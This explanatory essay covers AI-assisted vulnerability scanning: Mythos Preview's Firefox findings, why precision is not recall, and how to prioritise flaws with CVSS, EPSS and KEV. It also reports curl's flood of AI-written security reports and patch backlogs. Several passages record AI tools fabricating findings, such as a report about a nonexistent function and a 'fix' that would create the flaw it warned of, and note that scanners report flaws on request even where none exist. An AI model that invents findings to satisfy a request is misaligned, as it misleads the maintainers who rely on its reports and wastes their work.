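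Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its staff considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic's account gives neither rate, so the comparison rests on the staff's judgement.

Mozilla's results for its Firefox browser are more solid because they count flaws that Mozilla fixed. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that a scan with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. After a scan with an early version of Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, about 12 times as many. The better model probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since Mozilla may also have searched more of the browser the second time.

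According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, but the AI found bugs faster. AI bug reports had also improved a lot in a short time. Mozilla writes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that only months earlier, open-source projects mostly knew such reports as "unwanted slop" that took far longer to check than to produce.

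Other companies are also getting such results. In June, VulnCheck noted that AISLE, an AI security start-up, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw.

AISLE also tested whether small, cheap models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. VentureBeat reports that all eight models tested detected one in the FreeBSD operating system, and AISLE concluded that the surrounding system matters more than the model. The result shows that the ability to recognise this kind of flaw is widespread, although a model that called all code flawed would also have passed. The result is weaker evidence that small models could have discovered the flaw, because the researchers already knew which one they were looking for.

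### The flaws that a scan misses

None of these percentages measures how many flaws the models missed. Anthropic calls its 94.2% a "true positive rate", which in statistics usually means recall, the share of all real flaws that are found. Here it means precision, the share of checked findings that are real. Nobody has measured what share of all vulnerabilities Claude finds, but a reader used to the statistical term could conclude that it is 94%.

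Suppose a scanner reports 20 flaws in a program and 18 are real, so its precision is 90%. If the program contains 18 flaws, the scanner found them all, but if it contains 180, the scanner found only a tenth of them. The report would look the same in both cases. Checkers can identify false positives by examining each reported flaw, but they can't identify false negatives this way because the report doesn't list the flaws the scanner missed.

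Firefox shows how many flaws a scan can leave behind. After the first scan and its 22 fixes, the browser still contained most or all of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview later helped to find. Some may have been in new code or in parts that the first scan did not cover, but few can have been new, since Firefox 150 came only two versions later. Mozilla's Bobby Holley said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". The number of defects is surely finite, but it would be very hard to confirm that defenders had found them all, because a scan that finds nothing more may only have reached the limit of what the model can detect.

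Whether an AI finds a flaw also depends on luck. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to VentureBeat, the run that found it cost less than $50, but the whole search cost about $20,000, enough for at least 400 such runs. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so a customer who paid for a single run and got no findings would have learned very little.

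A scan can also find nothing because the scanner failed. Team Atlanta won the AI Cyber Challenge, yet its system silently failed on every task from one Java project, which contained seven planted flaws. Stricter checks reduce false positives, but they can also lead a system to reject real flaws, as happened to some teams at the reproduction stage. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran the program only once discarded the flaw as false.

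Merritt Baer, the chief security officer of Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that when security leaders report having scanned everything, they really mean "we have exhaustively scanned for what our tools know how to see". Language models can detect more flaws than those tools, but a scan that uses them still covers only the flaws they are able to detect.

### What tests with known flaws can add

Recall, the share of existing flaws that a system finds, can be measured only when those flaws are already known. The AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in software, and seven systems together found 86% of them. No single system found more than 16 of the 22 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, so a company using one of the systems should expect lower recall.

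The total also hides large differences between kinds of software. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, fuzzing found 54% of the planted flaws overall, but 75% of those in C and 17% of those in Java.

On CyberGym, an academic benchmark built from known vulnerabilities, language models went from finding under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). VentureBeat instead describes CyberGym as a test of reproducing vulnerabilities. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering one in millions of lines of code, so although the score is good evidence that models have improved, it doesn't show what share of unknown flaws a scan would find.

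A benchmark of past discoveries can contain only flaws that someone has found. A model's training data may also include descriptions of old flaws, which is why the AI Cyber Challenge used mostly new ones. Newly planted flaws avoid that second problem, but they include only the kinds of flaws their designers thought of.

These uncertainties affect how much comfort a clean scan should give. Suppose that one in five products like the hiring tool has a hole through which outsiders could read applicants' files. If a scan finds 85% of such holes, the chance that a product still has one after a clean scan is:

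(0.2 × 0.15) / (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8) ≈ 3.6%

If the scan finds only 40% of them, the chance is 13%. The scan is worth doing in both cases, since both figures are below the 20% chance beforehand. But the company could not honestly promise customers either figure unless it knew how well the scanner worked on software like its own.

### What a scan of the hiring tool would cover

The software company can scan all its own code and any open-source components the tool uses. The furniture retailer probably can't scan the company's code, because software companies seldom hand over the source, but it can ask what the company scanned, with which model and how many times. Those answers would be more useful than a statement that the scan found no problems.

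The scan would not cover some security problems. If the retailer gave every employee access to the applicants' files, or kept copies in an unprotected folder, the files would be exposed even if the tool's code had no flaws.

The tool can rank a qualified woman too low without crashing or being hacked, because it is applying what it learned in training. If a programmer had written an explicit rule that deducts points for career gaps, a model reading the code might point it out, though a search for vulnerabilities would not normally look for such a rule. A preference learned from past hiring records is spread across the numbers inside the ranking model and doesn't appear in any line of code. The company could fix every vulnerability that might leak applicants' files, and the tool would still miss just as many well-qualified women.

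## From a list of flaws to a judgement of risk

Suppose a scan of the hiring tool reports 40 flaws and testers confirm 36. The software company can't repair all 36 this week, and the list doesn't show which ones could harm applicants. Risk combines likelihood and severity, so the company also needs to know whether an attacker can reach each flaw, who might want to exploit it, and what would happen if they did.

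Assessors can seldom answer these questions from the code alone. Only a few dozen employees may be able to exploit a flaw in the page where recruiters export the shortlist, while anyone with a browser could exploit the same flaw in the public application form. Identity thieves would want applicants' home addresses and career histories, but hardly anyone would bother to attack a page that lists office opening hours.

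### CVSS, EPSS and the list of known attacks

The CVE Program, an international catalogue, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, and security staff call the entries CVEs. Three public measures help them decide which CVEs to deal with first:

| Measure | What it provides | Part of the risk it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | A score from 0 to 10, with 9 or more counting as critical | Severity |
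| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | The estimated probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | Likelihood |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) | A list, kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, of flaws that attackers have used | Likelihood, from past attacks |

The division isn't exact, because a CVSS score also reflects how easy an attack would be, such as whether the attacker needs an account. It doesn't estimate whether anyone will try. An EPSS figure can be misleadingly small because it covers only 30 days. If a flaw's probability stayed at 2% for twelve such periods, the chance of exploitation at some point would be 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%.

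EPSS and the catalogue also describe attacks anywhere in the world, so they don't show whether the software company's own tool is open to attack. Neither covers a flaw that the company has just found in its unpublished code. Users can adjust a CVSS score to their own circumstances, but the published score usually doesn't include those adjustments.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how CISA combines several kinds of evidence. Since June 2026, American federal agencies have had to ask whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers could fully automate the attack, and whether they would gain partial or full control. The answers determine the repair deadline. In the worst case, the agency has three days and must also check whether attackers have already broken in.

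### Two flaws in the hiring tool

Suppose two of the 36 flaws are in open-source components, so both have public scores. Flaw A, in a component that converts old word-processor files, could give an attacker full control of the server, but the hiring tool accepts only PDF files and never runs the converter. Flaw B, in the component behind the public application form, would let an outsider read the 300 most recent applications.

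| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.8 (critical) | 5.3 (medium) |
| EPSS probability | 10% | 2% |
| In the KEV catalogue | No | No |
| Does the tool run the flawed code? | No | Yes |
| Company's estimate of a successful attack this year | 0.1% | 10% |
| Applicants' files exposed in an attack | 5,000 | 300 |
| Expected number of files exposed | 5 | 30 |

Flaw A is worse by both public scores, but the expected loss from flaw B is six times as large. Multiplying probability by harm is easier to defend here than it was for discrimination or privacy in general, because both harms can be counted in files. Someone who mainly fears losing every file at once could still reasonably want to fix flaw A first.

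CISA's question about the internet would not distinguish the two flaws, because the hiring tool is online in both cases. Someone has to check whether the tool ever runs the converter. The answer can change, so the company should record why it postponed repairing flaw A. If the company starts accepting old word-processor files and the chance of an attack through that flaw rises to 10%, the expected loss becomes 500 files.

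### From false reports to trivial ones at curl

Maintainers of open-source software make such judgements about every report they receive. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project received three or four security reports a week in 2025. Assessing one could take several of the seven people on its security team hours or days, and only a small fraction of the reports described real vulnerabilities.

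AI had made up many of the others. In his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg showed one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, which removed the financial reason to send in guesses.

The false reports largely stopped, but the number of reports did not fall. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that from March almost every report used AI to some degree and that "slop" was no longer a problem. The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15% or 16%. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In his weekly letter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg mentioned about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days after it.

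In the talk, Stenberg said the reports were good but many were duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code. Others described real bugs that did not matter for security. Good reports also take longer to assess. A maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function after one search, but may spend hours on an accurate report of an obscure bug before finding that the bug does not matter.

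Anthropic's free scanning service gave curl a large batch to judge in November. It sent 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Bug without security importance | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
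| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The "completely wrong" finding had the matter backwards, and the proposed repair would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner's precision was therefore 91% if any real problem counts, but 11% if only vulnerabilities count. This difference largely explains how Anthropic can report that more than 90% of its checked findings are valid while some maintainers find the reports disappointing. These verdicts also replace the interim figures that VulnCheck had cited for curl.

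The 11% is partly due to curl's own rules, since the project had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of its vulnerability reports had turned out to be ordinary bugs. The scanner itself had rated 44 of the 45 findings as only low severity and the other as medium. Experts have also examined curl's code for decades, so it may contain fewer serious flaws than most programs, and other projects could see a higher rate.

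### Who decides how severe a flaw is

AI models, maintainers and users can rate the same flaw differently. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If a model rates nine in ten findings as high or critical, its ratings do little to help decide what to repair first.

Maintainers know their own code best, but they don't know how other people use it. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Stenberg explains that curl's team rates a flaw only from the point of view of curl itself, and that affected users might rate it differently. A flaw that is trivial in a program for downloading recipes could be serious in one that moves applicants' files between servers. Curl doesn't use CVSS scores, but rates flaws as low, medium, high or critical. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg reported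 that only one of the 22 flaws repaired in the October release was rated high.

Checking the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than the scan itself. Stenberg's talk cites an example from Contrast Security, a security software company. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. A company could save money by reviewing only the 1,000 findings rated high, but it would be relying on the model's severity ratings.

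Curl is trying to spread the work among more people. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. He accepts this risk because over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, and because he thinks researchers almost never understate a flaw's severity. Dismissing every minor report would not work, since a researcher can appeal and get a CVE identifier from someone else.

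Other projects have similar problems. The chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Many of the senders could not answer maintainers' follow-up questions. Cloudflare had praised Claude Mythos Preview's low rate of false positives, but its chief security officer told CyberScoop that AI scanners had made triage harder. AI tools tend to report flaws when users ask for them, even where there are none.

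### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, and its owner Microsoft tested a way to take this work off maintainers. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand whether each remaining problem was real and worked out a repair before contacting the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project on average. The six projects included ImageMagick, which processes images, and Netty, which handles network connections.

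By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 to 60 minutes, and that the checked reports with suggested fixes were much faster to deal with.

The results are encouraging, but the pilot had no comparison group. The projects came from a GitHub funding programme, so their maintainers may have had more time or interest than most. The pilot also can't separate the effect of the checking from that of the suggested repairs. The companies' researchers may have discarded some real flaws too, since at most a few in every hundred findings became reports. Missing some flaws is probably worth it for an overworked maintainer who gets a shorter list, but a company that needs to know about every flaw in its own product might prefer the longer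 one.

The other 41 repairs were only in the projects' source code, so they did not yet protect people who install official releases. Anyone can read an open-source project's code, so a repair may also show attackers where the flaw is. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) describes research into flaws that developers have repaired in a project's main code but not in its released versions. Such gaps used to be very hard to find, but finding them is now easy.

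### Why so few reported flaws have patches

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic said the number was low because most of the reports were still early in the 90 days before publication, some maintainers had probably issued patches without announcing them, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked the company to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

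The first reason should have mattered less over time. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 14% from May, because the later count includes flaws of every severity and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic's public ledger grew by 4,613 findings between VulnCheck's September and November counts.

The older reports are a better test because the 90-day period can no longer explain why they have no patch. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports of all severities by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, at least 967 of them, or 61%, had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 were probably wrong or trivial and didn't need one, since 1,129 of the reports sent by May had gone out without human review.

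VulnCheck's count of 217 repairs, repeated in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), is too low. Cornelißen explains that it covers only findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The figure of 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. VulnCheck's main complaint, that discovery is far ahead of repair, holds with either figure. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed findings.

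Companies can repair their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since a company can change its own code at once, while an open-source repair usually has to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic did not say how severe the vulnerabilities were, so the comparison shows more about speed than about how much the patches reduced risk.

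A patch protects users only after they install it. In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, 28% named the risk of breaking something as the reason for postponing a fix, and 22% named a lack of time. These figures come from OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), a guest article by the head of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors. Teams with a dedicated security role for AI threats were more likely to fix most new alerts right away (43%, against 23% of the others), but this may be because they had more money and staff.

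### 100,000 vulnerabilities and a week of outages

According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's count of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November and reached 100,222 that afternoon, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. Either count is more than double CVE.ICU's total of 48,150 for all of 2025, with six weeks of the year left. The pace has also increased during the year. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* gives CVE.ICU's total up to 29 October as 88,601, so more than 550 vulnerabilities a day were added over the next two weeks, compared with an average of about 130 a day in 2025.

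Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's CVEs, or about 0.5%. The total measures how many flaws people have found and published, not how many exist in software. Most of the flaws probably existed before they were found, so software can get safer even as the count rises, provided that the flaws are patched.

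More patches can also cause more breakdowns. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week in November. They write that this suggests the rush to patch "is itself breaking things", and link to a *Wall Street Journal* report.

That link is plausible but weak. Hendrix and Faler don't trace any of the five outages to a particular patch, and large organisations also have outages for other reasons. To establish the cause, we would need each organisation's account of what failed and what it had changed beforehand. The survey shows that security staff worry about patches breaking things, but it doesn't measure how often patches do.

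Installing more patches would make outages more likely even if staff did not rush. Suppose each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, however carefully staff test it. An organisation that installs 300 patches a year has a 26% chance of at least one outage from a patch (1 − 0.999^300), and one that installs 600 has a 45% chance. If staff also test less because they are in a hurry, the chance rises further. Postponing patches leaves known flaws open for longer, so an organisation has to weigh one risk against the other.

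### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have the advantage of going first, because a company can scan its own code and repair the flaws it finds before anyone else sees them. Mozilla did something close to this with Firefox, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public partly to give other defenders the same head start. Each repair also helps permanently, since nobody can exploit a flaw that has been removed, whatever model they use.

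Some of the evidence on attacks is reassuring too. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the discoveries are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, but the low number could equally mean that patches came out before attackers could use the flaws, or that attackers haven't used the newer ones yet. Cornelißen reports that the share of all vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

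But if the total doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. A 1.4% share of the 2025 total would be about 670 exploited flaws, compared with the 1,363 that VulnCheck has listed so far for 2026. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google's figures also show exploitation up by almost 100%. Neither figure shows how many of the attackers used AI.

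Attackers can use the same models to study published repairs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes it less useful to keep the details secret until a patch is ready. Curl's experience supports part of this. Stenberg says that whenever the project announces repairs, "an army of AI-using researchers" examines them for similar mistakes or omissions. Those researchers report what they find, but an attacker could do the same work and keep the results secret.

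Attacks do seem to be coming sooner. VulnCheck's median time from the publication of a vulnerability to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. That may overstate how much faster attackers have become, because when the number of new vulnerabilities doubles, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is recent, and the median can fall even if attackers work at the same speed. The security company CrowdStrike found that when a public demonstration of an attack existed, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. This figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean that most demonstrations lead to an attack within two days.

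Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more therefore depends largely on how quickly repairs reach users. It probably helps defenders more where one company owns the code, can repair it before publication and can update every copy itself. It probably helps attackers more where volunteers maintain the code and thousands of organisations install patches on their own schedules. Most large programs, including the hiring tool, combine both kinds of code.

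If the software company runs the tool on its own servers, it can protect every employer at once by installing the patch. If the furniture retailer instead runs its own copy and updates it once a month, it will install a patch released at a random time 15 days later on average. That would be soon enough if attackers needed 80 days to exploit the flaw, but if they needed only two days, applicants' files would be exposed for about 13 days on average before the retailer installed the patch.
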